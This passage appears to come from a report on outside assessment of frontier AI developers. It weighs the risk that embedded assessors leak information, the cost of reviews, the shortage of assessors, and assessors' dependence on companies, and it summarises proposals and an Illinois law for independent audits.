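Voluntary reports can reach the public sooner than disclosures required by law. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its most capable model on July 15 was an internal one called Model 2, which was slightly better overall than Mythos 5. The public learned roughly how capable the model was within weeks. METR saw scores for a Model 2, presumably the same one, but gave its readers only an estimate of the overall trend.

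### Leaks, cost and dependence

Assessors who work in a company's offices will learn things unrelated to their assessment. They may overhear a conversation about a new training method, or pick up working practices that would help a rival, without copying a file. Charnock and colleagues reply that a company can keep assessors on its own laptops, log what they open, seat them away from unrelated projects and make them wait before joining a competitor. With strict enough terms, assessors might leak less than the company's own engineers, who can often move straight to a rival.

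That reply is convincing for most safety questions, which assessors can often answer without seeing a model's design. It is less convincing for the causes of faster progress, which rivals would most like to know. Only assessors who see inside more than one company can compare them, as METR did in the *Frontier Risk Report*, so strict rules against working for several companies would prevent such comparisons.

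Outside reviews also take time from engineers, security staff and lawyers. Standard contracts and a single point of contact inside the company would save some of it. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so a review that catches such a weakness early could recover some or all of its cost. The shortage of qualified assessors is harder to solve. Few organisations can do this work, and the Accord's six signatories would need 36 permanent assessors if each took as many as Anthropic has.

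The assessors' dependence on companies is the more serious problem for readers. Even METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, needs their permission to see anything. NDTV notes that experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review. That gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying the company, even if nobody intends this.

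METR has judged Anthropic's risk reports harshly, which is some evidence that access has not made METR afraid to criticize the company. This is weaker evidence about other assessors, or about companies that have given no outside assessor access. A company that expects a bad review can decline to be reviewed, so the companies that have been reviewed may be those with the least to hide.

Brundage and colleagues propose making auditors disclose their financial ties, standardising contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and creating a body to supervise auditors. They also want alternatives to having companies pay for their own audits. Legislators have begun to require audits. According to Charnock and colleagues, an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to check whether they are complying with it. Companies subject to the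 law still choose their own auditors.
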